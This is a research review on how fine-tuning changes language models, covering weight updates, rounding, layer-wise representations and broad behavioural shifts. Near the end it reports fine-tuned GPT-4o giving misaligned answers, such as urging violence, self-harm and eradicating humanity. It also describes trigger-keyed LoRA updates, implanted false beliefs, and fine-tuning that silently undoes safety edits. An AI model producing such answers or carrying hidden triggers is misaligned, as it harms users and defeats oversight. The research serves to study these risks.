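W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the portion of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the number σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. Parts with a large σᵢ have the most influence on what the matrix does.

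The researchers took the ten strongest parts of each tuned matrix and used cosine similarity to compare their output directions with every output direction in the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, the strong directions nearly always had a close match among the old ones. After LoRA, many matrices contained strong directions that resembled none of the old ones. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a version trained on maths at rank 2,048 had none. Low rank therefore seems to be part of the cause, presumably because training has to fit the whole change into a few directions.

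The comparison partly supports the belief that LoRA is gentle. At ordinary settings, LoRA models lost less of their earlier ability than fully tuned models did, even when both had learned the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, LoRA models had more intruder dimensions and lost more of their earlier ability than the fully tuned ones.

To test whether the intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing it to 30 percent of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting got worse. So the intruder dimensions caused a good part of the forgetting while contributing little to the new skill.

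The damage can also add up. The team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. The model forgot the earlier tasks faster than a copy fully fine-tuned on the same sequence. A company that repeatedly merges and retrains its model might have the same problem, though a result from one small model is weak evidence for that.

### Counting the weights that change

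LoRA usually changes nearly every entry of the matrices it modifies. Full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can change every weight, but often seems to leave most of them alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they defined to include methods that learn from preferences between answers. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

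The changed weights were spread over almost all the matrices, and in the four models whose ranks the team reports, the updates averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in the comparison, became a strong reasoner through reinforcement learning but still shared 86 percent of its weights with its base model.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights may help explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better. But their further tests suggest that how many weights change depends more on the data than on the training method. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged.

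By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, measured changes in about 98 percent of Qwen3-14B's parameters with either reinforcement learning or supervised training.

Such counts depend heavily on the precision of the stored weights. Most released models keep each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. Reinforcement learning takes much smaller steps. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step moves a weight by about that much or less, so a weight near 0.02 would need about twenty steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. The training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the small steps accumulate.

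*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor. The training signal reaches nearly all the weights, but at the usual learning rates most individual updates are lost to rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares storage formats during training. In FP16, 2.4 percent of the weights visibly changed. FP16 is a 16-bit format whose values are spaced about eight times more finely than BF16's for weights of ordinary size. Only 0.07 percent of the weights visibly changed in an 8-bit format, and the sparsity was weak in 32 bits.

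In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for treating two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which meant that a weight of 0.0001 could change by a tenth and still count as unchanged. The choice of tolerance matters a lot for some models. In one of them, a much stricter tolerance lowers the share of unchanged weights from 96 to 72 percent. Using a test suited to BF16, Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 19 percent after supervised training. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised training does, although the exact shares differ from the earlier count.

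Rounding, too, is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning, with different data and methods. In one layer, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in at least one of two models changed in both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the starting model steers visible changes towards particular places.

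The 98 percent figure from Bai and colleagues is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues measured what is apparently the same released model and found 68 percent of its weights unchanged. Comparing the weights as 32-bit numbers could produce a gap like this, but Bai and colleagues report neither a number format nor a tolerance, and some of their other figures are hard to explain. They count 1.44 billion changed parameters, which is about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model. Their three models also moved almost exactly the same average distance, although the learning rate for supervised training was 50 times higher. Comparing all three with a model other than their true starting point would explain the similar distances, but this is a guess.

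Neither count measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. If 14 percent of the weights can hold the difference between a base model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a developer cannot assume that a model behaves much as it did before because most of its weights are unchanged.

### Updates that storage partly erases

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, an open 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, to make fewer slips in long programming tasks, such as declaring a job finished too early. In the matrices they adapted, the relative Frobenius distance between the old and new weights, as stored after rounding, was 0.000031, or about 0.003 percent. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. That gain is large for such a short distance, though it may be slightly overstated because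 they chose which version to release by its results on some of the same test's tasks.

Merging the update from training into the stored BF16 weights removed 66 percent of its length. NVIDIA also publishes a compressed version of the model, which keeps some weights in 8 bits and others in 4. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same update into that version, it lost 93 percent of its length, and the 4-bit weights they had adapted did not change.

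Rounding to BF16 shortened the update and changed its direction. The stored change was 34 percent as long as the trained update, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.24 to 0.28. As a result, the stored change moved the weights only about 9 percent of the intended distance in the intended direction.

Sandha and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding the weights at every training step, so that training improved the version customers would use. An ordinary LoRA update trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain after merging. A developer who tests an adapter separately and then merges it into a compressed model has therefore tested a different model from the one they ship. Rounding cannot be relied on to remove the side effects and keep the skill, because whether a change survives depends on its size relative to the gap between stored values, not on its usefulness.

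This work also contains some evidence for the belief that small updates are safer. Sandha and colleagues kept the update short to avoid side effects, and they report that the model's general abilities held up. Versions from later in the same run, which had moved further, solved fewer programming tasks. But the short update was only one of several safeguards. They also trained the model to imitate only the actions in their examples, which made up less than 6 percent of the text, and penalised drift in its reasoning.

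### Equal distances, unequal effects

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested more directly whether distance determines effect in *Not How Many, But Which*. They froze LoRA's matrix A and trained only a small number of entries in B, between 5,000 and 100,000. In some runs they picked these entries at random. In others they computed each entry's gradient on a few examples, which measures how fast the training loss rises or falls as that entry increases, and picked the entries whose gradients were large and mostly had the same sign across those examples.

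| Training and test | Model | Before | Random entries | Selected entries | All of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, school maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Supervised, average of seven tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% |

Under reinforcement learning, training random entries achieved almost nothing in these models. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the 25 most probable next tokens before and after training. With random entries, the lists stayed nearly the same, even though the updates had reached similar lengths. The selected entries did move 1.4 to 2.1 times as far, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference between 9.8 and 64.2 percent.

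The proposed explanation is that gradients vary more in direction during reinforcement learning than during supervised training. In reinforcement learning, gradients at different steps were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities close to 0. Most weight entries moved without a consistent direction, and only a few were pushed steadily one way. In supervised training, the similarities were between 0.61 and 0.85, so training almost any set of entries could teach the model the same thing.

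Results were less clear-cut for models that had already had assistant training. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, random entries raised the score on one maths test nearly as much as full LoRA did, but lowered it on another. Customers mostly start from assistants, so they can't assume that a badly placed update will do nothing.

The supervised results are more relevant to most customers, and they go against the belief that a small update has a small effect. Training 50,000 randomly chosen parameters improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 8.6 points, compared with 9.4 for full LoRA. Training fewer parameters saved memory but did little to limit the effect.

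### A medical model's update, taken apart

Most of the updates in these experiments were small and made for research. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two released models specialised for medicine: Google's MedGemma-4B, made from a Gemma 3 assistant, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, made from a Qwen2.5 assistant. The researchers subtracted the old weights from the new and computed the relative Frobenius distance of each matrix, along with the strengths of the directions in its update. Both updates changed weights throughout the network. In the Qwen pair, the average effective rank, which counts an update's directions but gives weak ones less weight, was about 478 in the attention matrices and 1,522 in the feed-forward matrices.

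They then added only a fraction t of the update back to the starting model:

W(t) = W + t(W′ − W)

At t = 1, the part of MedGemma's update that handles text reproduced 97 percent of its 8.5-percentage-point gain on medical exam questions. On 7,325 questions from non-medical tests, MedGemma's average accuracy was almost the same as the starting model's, but it had got worse on some tests, by 3.5 points overall, and improved on others. The researchers picked out these declines and improvements after seeing the results, so chance probably accounts for some of them.

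With half of the update applied (t = 0.5), MedGemma kept 86 percent of its medical gain and had about a quarter of the full update's losses on the tests that got worse. For the Qwen pair, the figures were 87 percent and about a fifth. So when the direction is fixed, a shorter distance can mean fewer side effects, as it seems to have done in the Nemotron run. This doesn't apply when comparing the distances of two different fine-tuning jobs, because their updates point in different directions.

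The researchers also looked for a part of the update that caused the losses but not the gains. Undoing MedGemma's changes to the feed-forward matrices reversed 59 percent of the losses but left only 36 percent of the medical gain. Undoing the changes to attention reversed 28 percent of the losses and left 70 percent of the gain. Applying only the feed-forward changes gave 70 percent of the gain, while randomly chosen parts of the update with the same number of parameters gave 81 percent on average. None of the components they tested accounted for the medical skill by itself, and none could be removed to eliminate the side effects without giving up much of the medical gain. But the tests were all multiple choice, and a finer division of the network might separate the gains from the losses better.

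### Why changing one answer changes others

A model with two weights shows why a short move can have wide effects. For an input (x₁, x₂), its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights. Suppose a developer wants to raise the output at (3, 4) by 1. Moving the weights by (a, b) raises the output there by 3a + 4b. Many moves make this equal to 1. The shortest is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and points in the same direction as the input. Gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps that reduce the error, arrives at this move if it starts from the old weights.

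The move can also change the output at inputs the developer did not target. At (4, 3), the output rises by 4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.96, almost as much as at the intended input, (3, 4). At (4, −3), it changes by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. All three inputs have length 5, so the change at each one equals its cosine similarity with (3, 4).

If all the inputs are doubled, the shortest weight change that raises the output at (6, 8) by 1 is (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. The output still rises by 0.96 at (8, 6) and by 0 at (8, −6), so the weights have moved half as far as before with the same effects. The distance the weights move therefore means little unless we know how strongly the outputs respond to them. Comparing the outputs themselves is more informative, for instance by KL divergence, which researchers also use to predict forgetting.

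The developer could require the output at (4, 3) to stay the same. With the original inputs, the only move that does this and still raises the output at (3, 4) by 1 is (−3/7, 4/7). Its length is about 0.71, more than three times that of the shortest move. It also lowers the output at (4, −3), which the shortest move leaves unchanged, by about 3.4, a worse side effect than the one it avoids. A model with billions of weights has far more room to protect many inputs at once, but ordinary training is not designed to protect them unless the developer includes them in the data or the training objective.

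### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that a similar limit holds for a broad class of models. They use "spillover" to mean the change in a model's outputs on a population of inputs that the developer chooses to check, such as questions unrelated to the fine-tuning. They define it as half the average of (f′(x) − f(x))² over those inputs, where f is the starting model and f′ is the fine-tuned one. The argument is easiest to follow for a model that outputs a single number.

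The proof begins with the directions in which training can move the weights. For each fine-tuning example, the gradient of the output gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The linear combinations of these gradients form the tangent space. With m examples, this space has at most m dimensions, far fewer than the billions of weights. In the two-weight model, the gradient at an input is the input itself, so the tangent space for the single example (3, 4) is the line through the origin and that point. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error is a linear combination of the examples' current gradients. If those gradients hardly change during training, the total move Δ stays almost entirely inside the tangent space.

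Fitting the examples also requires the weights to move a minimum distance. Let r be the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples at the start, and let σ be the largest change in the outputs on those examples that a move of length 1 can produce. Removing the errors then takes a move of length at least ‖r‖/σ. In the two-weight model, r is 1 and σ is 5, so the minimum distance is 0.2.

The last quantity is the overlap, γ. Each move of length 1 in the tangent space changes the outputs by some root-mean-square amount over the inputs being checked, and γ is the smallest of these amounts. Any move Δ in the tangent space therefore produces a root-mean-square change of at least γ‖Δ‖. If the only input being checked is (4, 3), γ is 4.8, and if it is (4, −3), γ is 0.

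Putting these together gives the lower bound:

spillover ≥ c × (γ‖r‖/σ)²

where c is a fixed positive constant. For the input (4, 3), γ‖r‖/σ is 4.8 × 1/5 = 0.96, which is exactly the change in output found above. Doubling all the inputs doubles both γ and σ, so the result stays the same. The distance that the weights moved does not appear in the bound at all.

Neural networks are not linear, so the proof has to control two errors. First, the gradients change direction as the weights move, which lets part of Δ leave the original tangent space. Second, the outputs curve away from the linear prediction. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink faster than the main term as the required change gets smaller, so a short move is one of the conditions that make the bound hold. Other theorists had used the same fact, that the weights stay close to where they started, to show that training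 reliably succeeds.

The theorem assumes that training uses gradient descent on the squared error, with small enough steps, and ends up fitting the examples exactly. It also assumes that the examples' gradients are clearly independent of one another, that gradients in general change slowly near the starting weights, and that the initial errors are small enough for the weights to stay in that region. Finally, the overlap must be above zero, because otherwise the lower bound on spillover is just zero.

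### How far the theorem applies

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, on small two-layer networks and on a model with one attention layer, a basic building block of language models. They trained each model on two groups of inputs, changed the labels on a few examples from one group, and fine-tuned it on those. Spillover on the other group rose with the overlap between the two. It could also grow as the other group moved further away, so inputs don't have to be similar to be at risk. The distant inputs were also larger, which helps explain this result, because in a linear model larger inputs magnify the effect of any change in the weights.

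They also tried penalising distance from the starting weights, a common way to protect a model's earlier abilities. The one-attention-layer model's weights moved much less, but the spillover was still large when the overlap was large. The two-weight model suggests why. If a penalty halves the move, the output at (3, 4) rises by 0.5 and the output at (4, 3) by 0.48. The intended change and the side effect both halve, so the ratio between them stays the same.

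These results don't apply directly to a company's fine-tuning job. Language models normally train on the log probability of the next token, not on squared error. The bound is also strongest for a handful of examples. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space but never removes one, so the overlap, which is a minimum over all these directions, can only stay the same or fall. With thousands of examples, the guaranteed spillover may be close to zero, although the actual spillover could still be large.

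The theorem also concerns whether outputs change, not whether they get worse, so spillover could equally be an improvement, like some of MedGemma's gains outside medicine. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap may help explain emergent misalignment, but they did not test this on a language model and say it needs more detailed study. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment even with rank-1 adapters.

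## What changes in the model's internal representations

Researchers compare a model's representations (its patterns of activation) before and after fine-tuning to find where in the network the training takes effect, since they can learn little about this from how far the weights move. Depth here means how much the representations change, and in which layers.

Fine-tuning usually changes later layers most, but it changes earlier layers too, and for some tasks the earlier layers seem to matter more. A developer who believes that it changes only the last layers will be wrong to expect the rest of the network to process every input as before.

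### How the belief began

For language models, the belief goes back largely to *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020). BERT is an early 12-layer Google model that analyses text rather than writing it. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words).

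They then fed Wikipedia text to the fine-tuned models and compared their activations with the original BERT's, layer by layer. In the model trained on sentence pairs, even the second-to-last layer remained very similar to the original, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical. The question-answering model began to differ after about layer 7. The parsing model differed from layer 4 or 5 onwards, which is most of the network.

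Freezing layers during training gave similar results. On sentence pairs, accuracy hardly dropped as long as the top two layers could still change. Parsing began to get worse when far fewer layers were frozen.

Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, "albeit with noteworthy variation across tasks". Later work repeats the exception for parsing less often than the main conclusion. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites the BERT work for the statement that fine-tuning mostly affects top layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) writes that developers who freeze the lower layers or add LoRA only to the later ones are also relying on an observation from BERT.

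Other early research on such models also found fairly conservative changes. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely kept their original arrangement. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman) studied two relatives of BERT on twelve tasks and found that the later layers of the tuned models had become so alike that the top few could be discarded. This is some evidence against the belief, because it suggests that the last layers can contribute little to a task even after training on it.

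### Four instruments

A *linear probe*, the kind of simple classifier that Jain and colleagues used, tests whether a layer contains a particular piece of information. The researcher runs labelled inputs, such as sentences marked as past or present tense, through the model and trains the probe to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe is as accurate after fine-tuning as before, the layer still contains the information.

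A probe can find only what the researcher labeled, and the model may not use what the probe finds. Merchant and colleagues used several probes, some more complex than linear ones, and most scores for grammar and meaning fell by no more than about 2 points after fine-tuning. But they cite other studies in which fine-tuned models relied on superficial cues and failed to use even simple grammatical knowledge. A powerful probe can also learn the task on its own, and some do surprisingly well on networks with random weights.

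*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole layers and needs no labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and records one layer's activations in two tables, X for the starting model and Y for the fine-tuned one. Each row is an input and each column a neuron. After subtracting each column's average,

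CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is high when inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

CKA is designed to ignore rotation and uniform scaling of the activations, since two networks can hold the same information along different directions. It also subtracts each activation's average across inputs, so fine-tuning could shift a layer's activations by the same amount on every input without lowering CKA.

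CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. If fine-tuning replaced the second neuron's signal with unrelated noise of the same size, the CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers would still be 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. That would be a serious loss if the second neuron determined whether the model refuses a request. CKA can also change when the network's behavior barely does, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

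The *logit lens* takes activations from an intermediate layer and passes them directly to the network's final steps, a normalisation and the matrix that scores each possible next token. The resulting ranking of tokens can show at what depth a prediction forms. But an intermediate layer may hold information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode, so a meaningless ranking does not show that the layer does nothing.

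An *activation difference* is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the starting model's, at the same layer and the same token of the same text. Averaging it over many texts shows what fine-tuning added to the activations on all of them, including the uniform shifts that CKA removes. This average is a list of numbers, so researchers need another tool, such as the logit lens, to interpret it. It can miss changes that point in different directions for different inputs, or that appear only on inputs absent from the sample.

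### The largest change and the most useful one

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with versions whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning. They used Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end.

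These results support the belief as far as the size of the change goes, although 0.94 is still a high similarity. They don't show that only the last layers' weights changed. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so the activations in layer 60 reflect weight changes in all 60 layers.

The researchers also predicted the next token directly from each layer's output, much as the logit lens does. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was below 5 percent for the first 50 layers and rose above 60 percent on one benchmark within the last 14. They interpret this as evidence that adaptation to the task emerges late. But any language model has to predict the next token by its last layer, so a late rise is probably weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular.

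In a more useful test, Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained only part of the network. They divided the layers into five equal blocks, put LoRA updates in some of them, and measured accuracy on school maths problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training a single inner block gave 37.5 percent, compared with 28 percent for ordinary LoRA in every layer. The best inner blocks also beat ordinary LoRA in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, but only by about 3 points. In the smallest model, training only the last block gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers.

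A test of recognising toxic text gave a similar result, this time with ten blocks in the 13-billion-parameter model. Training the fifth block gave 47.7 percent accuracy, while training the tenth gave 38.2 percent. If fine-tuning worked only through the last layers, training those alone should have been enough.

Their other evidence about the middle layers is weaker. Swapping blocks between the base and tuned models changed scores by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the example they give. They also suspect that new training overwrites old abilities in the top layers. But on one test of how well a model kept its original predictions, training the middle layers gave a perplexity of 14.54, the last layers 14.65 and all layers 14.70 (lower is better). These differences are too small to show much about side effects.

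### Whether the pattern comes from the model or the training

Merchant and colleagues already suspected that the late-layer pattern might come from how training works. The training signal starts at the output and often weakens as it passes backwards through the network. When it does, layers near the output receive larger updates, whatever their role in the model.

Billa tested this with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, from 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All but two of the models were transformers, the standard design for language models. For each run he measured the change at seven depths, using both CKA and the Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. He then fitted a straight line through the seven values. A positive slope means the change grows towards the output. Under ordinary training,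 the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs.

For the control, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that its length was 0.1 percent of the length of that layer's weights. This kept the direction of each update but removed the later layers' advantage in update size. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should have disappeared.

| Model | Predicting words: ordinary training | Predicting words: equal updates | Telling sentences apart: ordinary training | Telling sentences apart: equal updates |
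|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |

The table gives the slopes in Procrustes distance for two kinds of training. The first, predicting words, is closer to what customers do. With it, the slope grew in two models, shrank in two and disappeared in Pythia-160m. The second trains a model to give different sentences distinct representations, and with it the slope remained only in BERT.

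For word prediction, a difference that at first seemed to come from the design of the layers did not last in larger models. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, each layer's attention step feeds into its feed-forward step, whereas in CodeGen and Pythia the two steps run in parallel on the same input. With equal updates, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, so Pythia now had the steeper profile.

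When the sentence objective sends almost no signal to the early layers, the control's rescaling mostly amplifies noise. Some of the slopes may have vanished because of this amplified noise. Billa concludes that the late-layer pattern has several causes, and that their importance depends on the model, its size and the training objective.

The share of the change at the end of the network also varied widely. Measured with CKA, the last of the seven depths had at least 98 percent of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT-125m, but only 56 percent in CodeGen, 47 percent in Pythia and 41 percent in BERT-base. The belief that fine-tuning changes only the last layers is therefore roughly right for some small models and wrong for others. Billa used only Wikipedia text and did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the exact figures may not apply to a customer who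 tunes a finished assistant.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Stronger evidence against the belief comes from the middle of the network. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice or documents asserting false facts about one topic. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model and its starting model. They then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

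The researchers interpreted these average differences using the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that leads the model to repeat tokens, and records which token it predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Steering adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. When the researchers steered the same model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

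To check that they were not reading too much into the results, the researchers gave them to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could question the models five times, and it identified at least the broad purpose for 91 percent of them. An agent that could question the models 50 times but did not see the activation differences managed 39 percent. The first agent gave a largely correct and detailed description for 30 percent of the models, and the second for 1 percent.

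This result is consistent with the BERT research, which found that representations changed less on text unlike the training data, because a relatively small change can still be readable. The result also shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change representations halfway through the network, even on inputs where a developer would expect no effect.

Minder and colleagues raised the objection that their training data was unrealistically uniform. If every document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the input. They found good evidence for this objection when they reran three fine-tuned models, replacing the activations along the average difference with the starting model's values. All three got worse at predicting their training text, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the models had overfitted.

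Next, they mixed web text into the training data. Adding just one web text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average score no longer exceeded the level for naming the general topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. The team found few or no traces of ordinary chat training, which uses varied data. In models adapted to a professional domain, they found traces that were weaker but partly readable.

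Customer data probably falls between these extremes. A company's support transcripts are more varied than 40,000 documents about one invented set of facts, but they may share a product, a tone and a few topics. Readable traces are therefore plausible in customers' models, though likely to be fainter than in these experiments.

Finding no trace would offer little reassurance anyway, because the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted took hold even though half of the training documents were ordinary web pages. Mixing in other text may do more to hide what a model has learned than to prevent the learning.

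### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a fine-tuned model to describe its own update. They made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each of which made a model keep mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret code. They then trained another LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these updates. With both the adapter and an update attached, the model had to answer "What topic were you trained on?"

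With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers about 100 updates kept out of the adapter's training averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Without it, asking the model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the researchers hid the topic behind a new kind of trigger, an invisible character. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories that models had been fine-tuned on, scored 4.22.

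An update can contain enough information for an accurate description even when ordinary questions reveal almost nothing. But the method depends heavily on knowing what to look for. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news updates, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic updates, about the same as asking directly. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models.

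The objection about uniform data applies here too, because each update taught one topic or news event. A company's update may change many things at once, and developers don't have thousands of labelled examples of side effects they haven't discovered. Goel and colleagues expect larger and more varied training sets to help, but have not shown this.

### When internal and behavioural changes disagree

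Even a reliable measurement of internal change may not reveal how behaviour has changed. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports large internal changes that a common safety test did not detect. The researchers used LoRA to train four models on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mix of both, and tracked the activations on the same 750 prompts.

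Their method treats each prompt's activations as a point in space and links any two points closer than a chosen distance. As that distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops of linked points appear and later fill in. The distances at which this happens describe the shape of the whole set. The researchers compared these shapes at successive moments in training to measure how fast the representations were reorganising.

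Most of the reorganisation happened early in training. In one model, Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at around step 20 of 300. The three base models refused only about 2 to 3 percent of harmful prompts throughout training, so the refusal rate alone did not reveal the internal changes.

The mismatch arises partly because the behavioural measure was crude. When the researchers compared the models' next-token probabilities, they found that the outputs had changed as well. The internal reorganisation peaked at about the same time as the change in outputs or slightly before it. The fourth model, Phi-3, was already an assistant, and its refusal rate did change, to between 8 and 40 percent depending on the data and the stage of training. One assistant is weak evidence, but Phi-3 is the case closest to customer fine-tuning.

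Conversely, behaviour can change while a known internal feature stays the same. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five assistants to strengthen or weaken one direction in their activations. The direction tracked short answers in one set of edits and refusals in the other. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data and checked whether the edited behaviour lasted.

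The edit for brevity cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 69, but the models differed widely. One Llama model's answers stayed exactly as short, while the SOLAR model's grew from 72 tokens to 128, about their original length.

The refusal edit faded more consistently. It had reduced the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 61 percent, although only about 0.1 percent of the training examples were refusals. With reinforcement learning instead, the rate rose only to 7 percent. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results don't show that one method preserves edits better.

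Across all the runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of an edit to the weights. It changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as along random directions, but this change was nearly at right angles to the one that would have restored the original weights. Glass and colleagues think the old behaviour returned through other mechanisms, which they did not identify.

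In these experiments, the behaviour that returned was often desirable, since the models began refusing harmful requests again. But a customer's fine-tuning could cancel the effect of a provider's safety edit in the same way. The edit itself could remain almost perfectly intact, so inspecting the weights would not reveal the loss.

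## How narrow training data can change behaviour broadly

In this section, the depth of fine-tuning means how broadly it changes a model's behaviour. Developers who fine-tune a model on one subject usually expect its behaviour on other subjects to stay much the same. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly produced large changes in behaviour far outside the subject of the training data, sometimes with data that contained nothing harmful. They disagree about why this happens and how common it is.

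### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned several models, most importantly OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users in these examples never asked for flawed code, and the assistant never warned them about it.

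The researchers then asked the tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that some answers suggested violence as a way to get cash, told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity.

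The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight were chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how far the effect spreads, though a product that gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time would still be unusable.

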